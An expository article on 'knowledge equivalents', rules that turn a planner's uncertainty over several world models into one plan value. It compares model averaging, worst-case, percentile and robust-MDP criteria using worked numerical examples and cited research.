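# Knowledge equivalents: turning a posterior over models into one number for planning

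## The problem: many models, one decision

A knowledge equivalent is a single number that represents the value of a plan when the planner does not know which model of the world is correct. Each candidate model gives the plan its own value, and these values usually differ, so the planner needs a rule for combining them into one number. Filos (2022) named these numbers in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Planning with learned ignorance-aware models*, but statisticians and economists have worked on the problem since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly under the headings of model uncertainty and ambiguity. They still disagree about the answer. Some would average over the models, while others lower a plan's value when the models disagree about it. In some settings, especially exploration, people raise the value instead.

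### Models, posteriors and plan values

A planner's model gives, for every situation and action, the probabilities of what happens next and of the reward that follows. With a correct model, a planner can test plans without carrying them out. Programs that play board games at superhuman level can work this way because a designer can write down the rules of the game exactly. For most problems nobody can do that, so the model has to come from data, and a finite amount of data is normally compatible with more than one model.

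Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, a survey of the economic theory, gives the example of John and Lisa, two seventy-year-old smokers with the same cholesterol and blood-pressure readings, who consult the heart-risk calculators of five medical bodies. The calculators put John's chance of a heart attack within ten years at 25, 27, 25, 53 and 50 percent. Lisa's estimates range from 11 to 27 percent. The calculators use different data and medical models. John has to decide whether to buy insurance, and a policy may be worth buying if his risk is 53 percent but not if it is 25.

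A decision maker in this position can still find some models more credible than others. The posterior over models is the list of probabilities that the decision maker gives to the rival models after seeing the data. Bayes's rule produces it by multiplying each model's prior weight by the probability that model gave to the observed data, then rescaling the results so that they add to one. If three models have equal prior weights and the probabilities they gave to the data are in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2, the posterior is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The calculation assumes that the true model is on the list and gives no weight to a model that nobody thought of. Marinacci openly assumes that the true model is on the list, and calls the existence of a true model an unverifiable, metaphysical matter.

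The value of a plan under a model is the payoff to expect from the plan if that model is true. It is the sum of the payoffs of all the plan's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the model gives it. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the payoff is usually the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Either way, the value is an average over the outcomes possible under the model, so a plan with a value of 60 may yield 60 every time, or 120 half the time and nothing otherwise.

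### Ignorance and risk

Take two coins. Someone has tossed the first coin thousands of times and got heads on about half the tosses. Nobody has ever tossed the second, and it may be biased in either direction. Marinacci uses such a pair to separate two sorts of uncertainty. With the tested coin there is only risk, the chance that remains even for someone who knows the true model. The untested coin adds ignorance, which is uncertainty about which model is true. (Ignorance also goes by the names of epistemic uncertainty, model uncertainty and, among economists, ambiguity.)

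More data can reduce ignorance but doesn't change risk. Suppose that at the start every possible bias of the untested coin is equally likely. The standard deviation of the bias is then about 0.29. After a hundred tosses, fifty of them heads, it falls to about 0.05, but the probability of heads on the next toss is still one half, as it was at the start.

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the same distinction between ignorance, which belongs to the agent and can be reduced, and risk, which is inherent in the environment. Marinacci is more cautious about it, because all uncertainty that bears on a decision ultimately depends on what the decision maker knows. Calling a coin toss random, for example, is partly a choice about where to stop modelling. Marinacci still keeps the distinction on pragmatic grounds, and this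 seems right for planning too, where risk is whatever the models on the list treat as chance.

The obvious way to combine the models, averaging their probabilities with the posterior as weights, hides how much they disagree. Statisticians call the resulting distribution the predictive probability. Suppose one coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, at even odds, and every model of a second coin puts the probability of heads very close to one half. The predictive probability of heads is then about one half for both coins. But a bet that pays 100 on heads is worth either 0 or 100 under the models of the first coin, and very nearly 50 under every model of the second. Marinacci points out this loss of information with a similar pair. The rival rules differ on whether a planner should care about this spread in value across models.

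### Three plans, three models

Let the posterior be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as above, and let the planner choose among three plans with these values:

| Plan | Model 1 (0.5) | Model 2 (0.3) | Model 3 (0.2) | Model average | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 90 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 100 | 58 | 40 | 100 |

The model average is the mean of a plan's values, weighted by the posterior. For B it is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 0 = 66, compared with 60 for A and 58 for C, so a planner that averages chooses B. A planner that considers only the worst case chooses A, which yields 60 under every model, while B could yield 0 and C could yield 40. A planner that considers only the best case chooses C, which could yield 100. The three rules lead to different plans even though the beliefs and payoffs are the same.

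Many planners avoid the issue by planning with only the most likely model. In Marinacci's framework, this amounts to putting all belief on one model, which the survey calls dogmatic. In the example, the single-model planner also picks B, but it values B at 90, when the model average is 66 and there is a one-in-five chance of getting nothing. The inflated value causes harm once something else depends on it. For example, the planner would refuse a sure 70 for handing the task to someone else, even though 70 is more than the model average of every available plan.

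Planners that search thousands of candidate plans for the highest predicted value are prone to this sort of overvaluation, since some plans will score highly only because the model is wrong about them. Filos's thesis calls this overoptimisation, where the planning algorithm exploits the model's errors, typically in situations unlike anything in the training data and with potentially catastrophic results. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an unfamiliar road scene in which three models score three candidate trajectories. The trajectories that the first and second models score highest are both disastrous. A rule that combines all the scores selects the remaining trajectory, which is safe.

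### What a knowledge equivalent is

Knowledge equivalents are Filos's remedy. The thesis's abstract describes them as "ignorance-augmented objectives" and explains their purpose, which is to counter overoptimisation, but it gives no formula. The general shape is in the 2020 paper by Filos, Tigas and colleagues, one of the publications behind the thesis. Stripped of its driving-specific terms, their objective is

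best plan = arg max over plans π of ⊕ₘ V(π, m)

Here V(π, m) is the value of plan π under model m, and m ranges over the models with nonzero posterior probability. The operator ⊕ turns those values into one number, and "arg max" means the plan for which that number is highest. ⊕ can be the posterior-weighted mean, or the minimum, which guards against the worst case. Filos, Tigas and colleagues also consider the maximum, and they treat ordinary single-model planning as an operator that uses only one model's value.

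Their "value" is the logarithm of the probability that an expert driver would have taken a given trajectory, plus a term for ending up near the goal. It does not measure expected payoff. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities, so a trajectory to which one model gives almost no probability scores badly even when the other models rate it highly. An average of expected payoffs does not have this built-in penalty, so a result about one kind of average does not automatically carry over to the other.

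A knowledge equivalent is a rule that maps the spread of a plan's values over the posterior to a single number, which the planner then maximises. If a plan has the same value under every model, as A does, the rule should return that value; otherwise the number might still rank plans, but it would not be an equivalent. The mean, the minimum and the maximum all meet this condition. So does planning on the most likely model, a degenerate knowledge equivalent that ignores the plan's value under every other model. *Rational Inattention via Ignorance Equivalence* (Müller-Itten, Armenter and Stangebye, 2021) introduces the economists' "ignorance equivalent", which is a different idea. It is a fictitious action, with its own payoff in each state of the world, that stands in for a whole menu of choices when information is costly.

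### The certainty equivalent and the ambiguity premium

The knowledge equivalent is most closely related to the certainty equivalent of a gamble, which is the sure amount a person would find as good as the gamble. If a coin toss pays 100 or nothing, and a person's utility is the square root of the payoff, the expected utility is half of 10, or 5. A sure 25 also has a utility of 5, so the certainty equivalent is 25. The gamble pays 50 on average, and economists call the difference of 25 a risk premium.

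A knowledge equivalent does the same for uncertainty across models. It is the value at which the planner would be indifferent between the plan in question and a plan worth that amount under every model. B's knowledge equivalent is 66 under averaging and 0 under the worst-case rule, which gives some idea of how severe that rule is. Marinacci first takes a certainty equivalent within each model and then another across the models, and allows a different curve at the second step for a person who minds ignorance more than risk.

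The analogy does not hold over many repetitions. Luck within a model evens out, so someone who takes the coin toss a thousand times will average close to 50 per toss, but the true model stays the same each time. If model 3 is right, a planner that runs plan B a thousand times will average zero, and it can do better only by learning and then changing its plan.

The ambiguity premium, the counterpart of the risk premium, is the model average minus the knowledge equivalent. For plan B it is 66 under the worst-case rule, zero under averaging and minus 24 under the best-case rule. For plan A it is always zero, because the models agree about A. When the models disagree, a rule is ignorance-averse if it values a plan below the model average, giving a positive premium, and ignorance-seeking if it values the plan above the average, giving a negative one.

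Marinacci uses the phrase more narrowly, for one term in a quadratic approximation to the certainty equivalent. The term is half the variance of a plan's expected payoff across models, multiplied by the amount by which the decision maker's aversion to ignorance exceeds their aversion to risk. For someone neutral about risk, the two usages give the same number, as far as the approximation holds. The formula separates how much the expected payoff varies across models, which depends on the evidence, from how much the decision maker minds, which is a matter of taste. In the example, the variance is 1,164 for B, 516 for C and zero for A, so anyone with even a slight distaste for ignorance would mark B down by more than twice as much as C.

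### Ensembles as a stand-in for the posterior

With three models, a planner can do these sums by hand. But a neural network may have millions of adjustable parameters, and every setting of them is a different model, so nobody can compute the exact posterior. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a handful of separately trained models that serve as rough samples from the posterior. Filos, Tigas and colleagues train each member from its own random starting parameters on a random resample of the training data, in which some examples appear more than once and others are left out. The model average becomes a plain mean over the members, since likelier models should turn up more often, and the worst case becomes the lowest of a few numbers. Where data are plentiful, the members' predictions should be close because they have all had to fit the same facts. In unfamiliar situations, their predictions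 can differ because no data have forced them to agree.

Filos, Vértes and colleagues say only that ensemble members can be seen as samples from the posterior "under certain assumptions", and they cite arguments that the members need to be diverse if their disagreement is to capture ignorance well. Even perfect samples can mislead when there are few of them. If five models are drawn independently from the example's posterior, the chance that model 3 never comes up is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. B's worst value in such an ensemble is 70 or 90, so a worst-case planner will choose B, the plan its rule was meant to avoid. With ten members the chance falls to about 11 percent. The lowest value never rises as members are added, so the size of the ensemble affects how cautious the planner is, even if no one intended it to. The mean does not drift in one direction as the ensemble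 grows.

Ensembles also take memory in proportion to the number of members. Filos, Vértes and colleagues instead gauge uncertainty with one model and one value function, a network that directly estimates future reward. They compare the value function's estimate for the current state with estimates made by running the model forward one step, two steps and so on, each time adding the predicted rewards to the value function's estimate for the state reached. If the model and the value function are both accurate, all these estimates coincide, so a wide spread is a sign of ignorance. A narrow spread is weaker evidence of accuracy, since a model and a value function that are wrong in matching ways would also agree. The spread is also only a proxy for ignorance, because the estimates are not samples from a posterior over models. Filos, Vértes and colleagues can still make an agent seek, ignore or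 avoid uncertainty by adding a positive, zero or negative multiple of the estimates' standard deviation to their mean.

### Drawing one model at random

Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, also starts from the posterior. The planner draws one model at random from the posterior and adopts the plan that is best under it. In the example, B is best under models 1 and 2 and C is best under model 3, so the planner picks B 80 percent of the time and C 20 percent. It never picks A, because A is not best under any model.

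Thompson sampling chooses between plans, but it is not a knowledge equivalent because it does not assign each plan a single sure value. B scores 90 on one draw and 0 on another. Under the model average, a single Thompson choice is worth 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 58 = 64.4, slightly less than the 66 from choosing B outright. People accept that loss when they face many decisions in a row, since trying different plans can produce data that a single favourite never would. Even then, there would be little to gain in this example, because B's scores differ so much under the three models that running it a few times would normally show which model is true.

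## The neutral view: average over the models

On the neutral view, a plan is worth its model average, and disagreement among the models is neither good nor bad in itself. This is the standard position in Bayesian decision theory, and it rests on the claim that a probability should count the same in a decision wherever it comes from. For example, a one-in-five chance of failure should count the same whether it is the known failure rate of a machine part or a one-in-five suspicion that the whole design is wrong. If so, a planner can multiply each model's probability by the chance of each outcome under that model, add the results across models, and use the totals to calculate one expected value.

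### From two stages to one

Marinacci traces the claim to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1920s began to treat a person's probability for an event as their willingness to bet on it. People can bet on one-off events, such as an election result, as well as on coins and dice, so every kind of uncertainty can have the same sort of probability. Bets on models are more awkward, since nobody may ever find out which model was true. Marinacci accepts that such bets are hypothetical, but adds that if the models differ enough, an observer can work out someone's probabilities for the models from their bets on ordinary events.

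In one of Marinacci's examples, a football match cannot end in a draw, and the home team's chance of winning is 1/5 in rain, 1/2 under cloud and 7/10 in sunshine. Each kind of weather is a model. Suppose that the posterior is 0.4 for rain, 0.2 for cloud and 0.4 for sunshine, and that a bet pays 100 if the home team wins and nothing if it loses. The bet is worth 20 in rain, 50 under cloud and 70 in sunshine, so its model average is 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 46.

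Now ignore the models and list the ways to win. Rain and a home win have a joint probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. For cloud and a home win it is 0.10, and for sunshine and a home win 0.28. These add up to 0.46, so the bet is simply a 46 percent chance of 100, with an expected payoff of 46. In general, if p(m) is the posterior probability of model m, P(o | π, m) the chance of outcome o when the planner follows plan π in that model, and u(o) the payoff, then

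Σₘ p(m) Σₒ P(o | π, m) u(o) = Σₒ [Σₘ p(m) P(o | π, m)] u(o)

The left side is the plan's value averaged over the models, and the bracket on the right is the predictive probability of the outcome. The two sides are equal because they add the same products in a different order. The substantive assumption comes earlier, when we weight each model by p(m) exactly as we would by a known chance.

The football match also shows why neutral theorists distrust a sharp distinction between ignorance and risk. In the version above, uncertainty about the weather is uncertainty about which model is true. Someone else could treat the weather as a chance event within a single model, with the same probabilities, and the bet would then involve only risk. The model average is 46 either way, but a rule that penalises ignorance would give the bet a value below 46 under the first description and 46 under the second,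 although neither the match nor the bettor's information has changed. An opponent can answer that weather is a convenient example because there are long records of how often it rains, and that the distinction matters most where no such records exist.

There is also a formal argument for averaging, a theorem by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues that Marinacci reports. It applies to people whose preferences satisfy the axioms that Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. They must also like a bet on event F at least as much as the same bet on event E whenever every model makes F at least as likely as E. Such people rank plans by averaging each plan's expected utility over the models. The argument depends on Savage's axioms, of which critics most often reject the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two plans cannot depend on the outcomes they share.

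### Equal means, equal rank

A neutral planner looks only at a plan's mean value, so it ranks two plans with the same mean equally, however much the models disagree about one of them. An urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or green in an unknown proportion. A bet that pays 100 on red is worth 33.3 whatever the proportion. The same bet on green could be worth anything from 0, if there are no green balls, to 66.7, if there are 60. With equal weight on each of the 61 possible numbers of green balls, its mean value is also 33.3. The neutral planner is indifferent between red and green, and would choose green if its prize rose to 101.

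The planner would be just as indifferent if someone revealed that the urn held exactly 30 balls of each colour. Marinacci finds this hard to believe, because the planner would then have much better information.

On the neutral view, better information is worth having when it can change what the planner does. Suppose the planner could look inside the urn before choosing a colour. If the proportion is unknown, looking would let it bet on the most common colour, raising its chance of winning from 33.3 percent to about 50.3 percent on average, a gain of about 17 percentage points. If the planner already knows that there are 30 balls of each colour, a look is worth nothing. Averaging therefore responds to ignorance only when the planner has a chance to reduce it, which is the idea behind Bayes-adaptive planning. For a single bet with no chance to look, the neutral planner ignores the difference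 in information.

### What averaging guarantees

If every model has some posterior weight, an averaging planner never picks plan X when another plan Y does at least as well under every model and better under at least one, because Y has the higher average. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, call a plan that no other plan beats in this way admissible. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, calls it Pareto-optimal, and proves that averaging yields such plans in environments where the next event may depend on the whole history.

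Hutter also gives a limit on how much a rival plan can gain under any one model. Suppose the rival is 10 worse than the averaging planner's choice under a model with weight 0.5, and equal to it under every other model except one with weight 0.2. Under that one model the rival can be at most 25 better, because a larger gain would give it the higher average.

Admissibility alone doesn't decide much, since in the three-plan example no plan beats another under every model. But Hansen and Sargent point to a partial converse, that under certain conditions every admissible rule is best on average for some set of probabilities over the models. A cautious planner with an admissible rule then behaves like an averaging planner who gives the bad models more weight. Neutral theorists can fairly ask why the cautious planner doesn't either adopt those probabilities as its beliefs or act on the beliefs it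 already has.

Averaging also makes it easy to plan ahead. A planner could use its prior to decide today what it will do after each possible set of data, or it could wait for the data, update to the posterior, and average then. Hansen and Sargent show that both routes lead to the same choices, provided that the options open after one set of data don't depend on what the planner would have done after another. They conclude that a statistician can work out the posterior and hand it to a decision maker, who needs nothing else from the statistician.

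### Averaging the values or averaging the models

"Model average" can mean three different calculations, and they can favour different plans. A planner can average a plan's values across the models, or it can average the models into one and evaluate the plan in that model. Some planners average log-likelihoods instead.

Suppose a plan has two steps and is worth 1 if both succeed. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 under the favourable model and 0.1 under the unfavourable one, and the two models are equally likely. The plan is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the favourable model and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the unfavourable one, for an average of 0.41. If the planner averages the models instead, each step has a success probability of 0.5, and the plan is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A planner that averages values would therefore refuse a guaranteed 0.3 in place of the plan, while one that averages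 models would accept it.

The argument for neutrality supports 0.41. The blended model treats the steps as independent, as if the true model were redrawn at each step, but success at step one is evidence for the favourable model. After one success, the posterior for that model rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of a second success is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The first success has probability 0.5, so the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Hutter's mixture gives this answer because it averages the probabilities of whole histories rather than single steps. Hutter proves that a fixed plan's value in such a mixture equals the weighted average of its values in the separate environments.

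Blending the models can also overvalue a plan. If the plan pays 1 when at least one of the two steps succeeds, it is worth 0.99 under one model and 0.19 under the other, an average of 0.59. In the averaged model it is worth 0.75. Blending therefore undervalues plans that need a run of successes and overvalues plans that rely on a backup, because it ignores that the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

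Averaging the models is popular because it is easy. *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (2017) notes that the result is an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Planners solve these problems by working backwards from the last step, giving each state a value as they go. In *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) study the alternative, which is to find the single plan with the highest average value across the models. They call this the weighted value problem, and it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

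Finding the plan with the best average result is difficult because the same plan has to serve under every model. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out that a state no longer has a single value, because its value depends on an unknown model. In the two-step plan, the right probability for step two is 0.82, but a planner working backwards with averaged chances would use 0.5.

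The two calculations agree when there is only one step, as in the football bet. They also agree in the two-step case if the doubts about the steps are independent, so that success at step one is no evidence about step two. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) shows more generally that, for a fixed plan in a Markov decision process, the posterior mean of the plan's value equals its value in the averaged model plus a series of corrections. The main corrections depend on how uncertain the planner still is about the transition probabilities. With enough data, the corrections become small.

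Steimle and colleagues found a similar pattern in test problems about machine maintenance. They compared the weighted value problem with the "mean value problem", the usual shortcut of replacing uncertain parameters with their averages. When the models were much alike, the shortcut gave plans close to the best available. The benefit of solving the weighted value problem tended to grow as the models differed more. So the shortcut is least reliable when the models disagree a lot, which is also when the choice between neutral and cautious rules matters most.

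### Averaging log-likelihoods

The driving planner of Filos, Tigas and colleagues averages the logarithms of the likelihoods that the models give a trajectory, which amounts to taking a geometric mean. They call this "model averaging" and describe it as using the predictive posterior, but the predictive posterior averages the likelihoods themselves.

Averaging likelihoods and averaging their logs can favor different trajectories. Suppose two equally credible models give trajectory X likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, and both give trajectory Y a likelihood of 0.4. The ordinary mean is 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Y, so a planner that averages likelihoods picks X. Averaging logs ranks trajectories by their geometric mean, which is 0.3 for X (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1) and 0.4 for Y. A planner that averages logs picks Y, where the models agree.

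This affects how to read their results on nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving. Filos, Tigas and colleagues measured the average distance between predicted trajectories and the ones drivers took. In the Boston scenes, the error was 3.64 for an earlier planner that used a single model, 3.39 for the average of logs and 3.29 for the worst-case rule. In Singapore, the error was 3.48 for the average of logs and 3.43 for the worst-case rule. These results compare a mildly cautious rule with a very cautious one, because the average of logs already penalizes trajectories whose likelihoods differ between models. They therefore don't show that pessimism beat neutrality. The neutral rule for likelihoods would have been the predictive posterior, which they did not include among their operators.

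The later rule of Filos, Vértes and colleagues averages predictions of future reward directly, so it is neutral about reward if it adds no bonus or penalty for the spread of those predictions.

### Neutral on which scale?

Whether the average of logs is neutral or averse depends on whether value is measured in log-likelihoods or likelihoods. X's log-likelihoods are −0.11 and −2.30, and its knowledge equivalent is their mean, −1.20, so the ambiguity premium is zero. Converted back to a likelihood, the same knowledge equivalent is 0.3, while the mean likelihood is 0.5, so the premium is 0.2. With any curve that rises but gradually flattens, averaging on the curve's scale and then converting back gives less than the plain mean whenever the models disagree. A rising curve that gets steeper gives more than the plain mean. If the planner averages squared likelihoods, for example, X comes out at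 about 0.64, and the rule is ignorance-seeking on the original scale.

A planner that is neutral on one scale is therefore averse or seeking on others, so calling a rule neutral means little until we fix the scale. Expected utility theory uses the scale on which a person averages over known chances, and a neutral person averages over models on the same scale. The person with square-root utility, for example, values a fair coin toss for 100 at a sure 25. If they are neutral about ignorance, they also value a plan at 25 if it pays 100 under one of two equally likely models and nothing under the other. They would be ignorance-averse if they valued the plan at less than the coin toss.

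For the driving planner, the designer's goal has to fix the scale, because the log-likelihood of a trajectory is not an average over chance events and so there is no treatment of known chances to compare with its treatment of models. If the designer wants the car to match the expert's choice as often as possible, and every match is worth the same, then the value of a trajectory is its likelihood, and the neutral choice is X. A designer who thinks that a very low likelihood is a sign of danger might prefer logs. The caution then comes from the designer's choice of score, even though the planner itself only averages.

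### Caution in the utilities

The usual objection to averaging is that it hides disagreement between models. The average risk of a manoeuvre can be the same whether a car's models all give it a small risk or differ about whether it is safe, yet the second case seems to need more care. On the neutral view, a designer who wants more care should put it in the utilities, by giving bad outcomes scores that reflect how bad they are.

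Suppose overtaking saves time worth 1 point. Two equally credible models put the chance of a crash at zero and at 1 in 500, so the average is 1 in 1,000. If the designer scores a crash at −500, the expected loss is 0.5 and the car overtakes. At −10,000, the expected loss is 10 and the car waits. The planner averages over the models in both cases, and only the designer's score for a crash changes. The same reasoning applies to Marinacci's example of an engineer designing a supporting beam. The cost of a design is the price of the beam, plus a large damage cost if the beam breaks. A higher damage cost leads the engineer to choose a thicker beam, without a separate penalty for uncertainty about the material.

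Hansen and Sargent consider a decision maker who must choose between two models after seeing some data. If the priors are equal and the reward for being right is the same for either model, the best choice is the model that made the data more likely. Now suppose one model represents faulty brakes and the other sound ones, and correctly identifying faulty brakes is worth ten times as much. The decision maker should then act as if the brakes are faulty even when the data are nine times more likely with sound brakes. In Hansen and Sargent's formula, a tenfold utility has the same effect as tenfold prior odds. Someone who saw only the decision could not tell whether it came from pessimistic beliefs or from a high value placed on safety.

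This is a good answer to the charge that averaging is reckless, but an incomplete answer to the charge that it ignores disagreement. Suppose another manoeuvre saves 1 point and every model gives it a crash probability of 1 in 1,000. A neutral planner ranks it level with overtaking, however large the penalty for a crash, because utilities attach to outcomes and the outcomes have the same average probabilities. A designer who raises the penalty to make the car careful in unfamiliar situations will also make it more timid in familiar ones.

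Some of the apparent difference between the two risks returns when the decision covers many cars. If 10,000 cars each perform the manoeuvre once, the designer should expect about 10 crashes, give or take a few, with the well-understood risk. With the disputed risk, there will be either none or about 20, since the same model is true for every car. If 20 crashes are more than twice as bad as 10, for instance because they would end the whole programme, a neutral planner that scores the fleet's total will prefer the well-understood manoeuvre, even without any special dislike of ignorance. The dispute remains for a single decision that affects nothing else, where the neutral view is that disagreement between models should make no difference.

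Hansen and Sargent also point out that averaging assumes full confidence in the prior and in the models. Savage knew that people are often vague about their own probabilities. In a 1957 letter to Karl Popper, he offered to adopt any good mathematical model of vagueness, but added, "I despair of finding one". A neutral theorist can treat doubt about the prior as another layer of uncertainty and average over that too. Someone torn equally between giving a model a weight of 0.5 and a weight of 0.9 would use 0.7. This works as long as the person can put probabilities on the doubt and the list of models includes the true one. Utilities cannot make up for a missing model. If every model on the list gives a crash zero probability, the car will overtake no matter how low a utility its designer gives a crash.

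## The ignorance-averse view: mark plans down where models disagree

An ignorance-averse planner gives up some average value for a plan whose value depends less on which model is true. In the three-plan example, A's model average is 6 points below B's, but A protects the planner against model 3, under which B is worth nothing. Whether that protection is worth 6 points depends on whether the planner could recover from such a failure, and on how far it trusts the posterior, which gives model 3 a one-in-five chance of being true.

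### When a lower average is worth accepting

*Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a new patient whose response to treatment depends on physiological traits that nobody has observed. The doctor has a rough idea of how common the traits are, from earlier patients or an expert's guess, and learns more during treatment. But the doctor has only this one patient to learn from, and treatment can do permanent harm.

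A neutral planner can allow for permanent harm by giving it a very low value. If B's failure under model 3 rules out everything that might have come later, its value there should be much lower than 0, perhaps −1,000. But with a loss that large, the choice depends on very small differences in the posterior. Suppose model 3 has a weight of 1 percent and the other two models share the rest in the ratio 5 to 3, as before. B's average is then about 72, compared with 60 for A. If model 3 has a weight of 3 percent, B's average falls to about 50, while A is still worth 60. Few posteriors are accurate enough to distinguish 1 percent from 3 percent, and an ensemble of ten has about an 82 percent chance of missing a model with a weight of 2 percent. A's value is 60 whatever the weights are. The case for aversion is therefore strongest when errors are permanent and the posterior is rough, because the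 average then depends mostly on the numbers the planner knows least about.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that the people who supply the prior often have little to base it on, and this is enough for the argument. Their stronger claim, that any belief about the models is bound to be wrong because the true model deserves all the weight, goes too far, since a forecaster who gives rain a 20 percent chance has not necessarily made a mistake when it rains.

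The list may also contain no model that is exactly true. Marinacci and co-authors (2025) treat every model on it as a simplification, and they extend worst-case reasoning to cover errors in the models as well as the choice among them. Averaging seems harder to extend in this way, because the posterior weight of a model known to be false is not the probability that it is true.

### The worst case

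The simplest averse rule values a plan by the model under which it does worst:

K(π) = minₘ V(π, m)

In the three-plan example it picks A. Filos and colleagues trace the rule to work by Abraham Wald in 1939.

The rule ignores the posterior weights. If model 3's weight fell from one in five to one in a million, B's average would rise to about 82.5, but the planner would still choose A. The rule also can't rank plans when every conceivable model has some weight. A posterior over the parameters of a neural network may give every setting at least a tiny probability, and some settings will predict disaster whatever the planner does, so all plans have the same worst value. Filos and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that CVaR may work better with such a posterior, where a bad prior or a crude approximation can include a trivial, pessimistic model.

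Anyone who uses the worst case therefore has to leave some models out first, and which ones they leave out can matter more than the rule itself. With an ensemble, they make this choice by setting the number of members. If a plan's values follow a normal distribution, the lowest value is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean for 3 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100.

Suppose the values have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The plan's expected score is 83 with an ensemble of 3 members, 69 with 10, and 50 with 100. A planner that could get a guaranteed 75 instead would usually choose the plan if its ensemble had 3 members and reject it if the ensemble had 10, although the data and the posterior are the same. So a report that a worst-case planner did well, or was too cautious, means little unless it gives the ensemble size.

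### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed criteria that let the planner disregard a stated share of the posterior. The basic one scores a plan by the highest value that it reaches or exceeds with posterior probability at least 1 − δ:

K(π) = max { y : P[V(π, m) ≥ y] ≥ 1 − δ }

In finance this quantity is called value at risk. It is the worst case when δ is 0 and the median when δ is 0.5. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, say that people commonly choose a small δ, such as 0.05.

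At δ = 0.1 the scores are 60 for A, 40 for C and 0 for B, so the planner picks A. At δ = 0.2 B's score rises to 70, because B is worth at least 70 under models 1 and 2, which together have a weight of exactly 0.8. The planner now picks B. This score is above B's model average of 66, so at this setting the rule is ignorance-seeking about B. B would still score 70 if it lost a million under model 3.

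Behzadian and colleagues consider the score useful in practice because it is also a guarantee. With δ = 0.05, the plan has a 95 percent chance, under the posterior, of doing at least as well as its score. If the score is too low, planners can collect more data or try another method before they commit. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the posterior, particularly in the tail, which a small ensemble represents worst. Someone who is cautious because the posterior is rough therefore has little reason to trust its fifth percentile.

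The criterion can also penalise hedging. Suppose a buyer can order from either of two suppliers, and each would fail under a different model with a weight of 0.04. An order from one supplier is worth 100 if it arrives and nothing if it doesn't. At δ = 0.05, either supplier alone scores 100, because the 0.04 chance of failure is below δ. If the buyer splits the order, half of it fails to arrive under each of the two models. Their combined weight is 0.08, which exceeds δ, so the split order scores only 50. The criterion therefore ranks a single supplier above the split order, although only the split order guarantees that something arrives. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) attributes the general fault to the percentile ignoring everything beyond it in the tail.

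### From percentiles to robust decision processes

The percentile criterion is also hard to compute. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, Delage and Mannor proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard for general uncertainty about the parameters, even when only the rewards are uncertain. This is because a percentile of the total value does not break down into separate problems for each step. Which models count as the worst 5 percent depends on the whole plan, so changing the fifth action can change the best first action.

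Delage and Mannor found a way round this that works well mainly when the planner has plenty of data, and so little ignorance remains. The planner maximises an approximation to the average return that includes corrections for uncertainty, and the resulting plan is close to the best one by the percentile criterion. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, though it is larger for small δ.

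For smaller datasets, researchers commonly use robust Markov decision processes, which replace the single set of transition probabilities with a range. The planner looks for the plan with the highest worst-case value, where each plan is evaluated under the probabilities in the range that are worst for it. If the range contains the true probabilities with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the plan's worst-case value is a lower bound on its true value with at least that probability. This bound is usually below the best percentile value but has the same kind of guarantee.

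This problem is still NP-hard in general. It becomes manageable if the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently, a condition called rectangularity. The planner can then work backwards as in an ordinary decision process, but using the worst probabilities for each action.

Rectangularity makes the planner more cautious. Suppose all the models agree that exactly one of two bridges is closed, which delays a driver by 20 minutes, but disagree about which one. A route over both bridges has a 20-minute delay under every model. The independent opponent can close both, so the planner expects a 40-minute delay and marks the route down even though the models agree about its value. Rigter describes a partial remedy, the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which limits how many times the opponent can depart from the expected probabilities.

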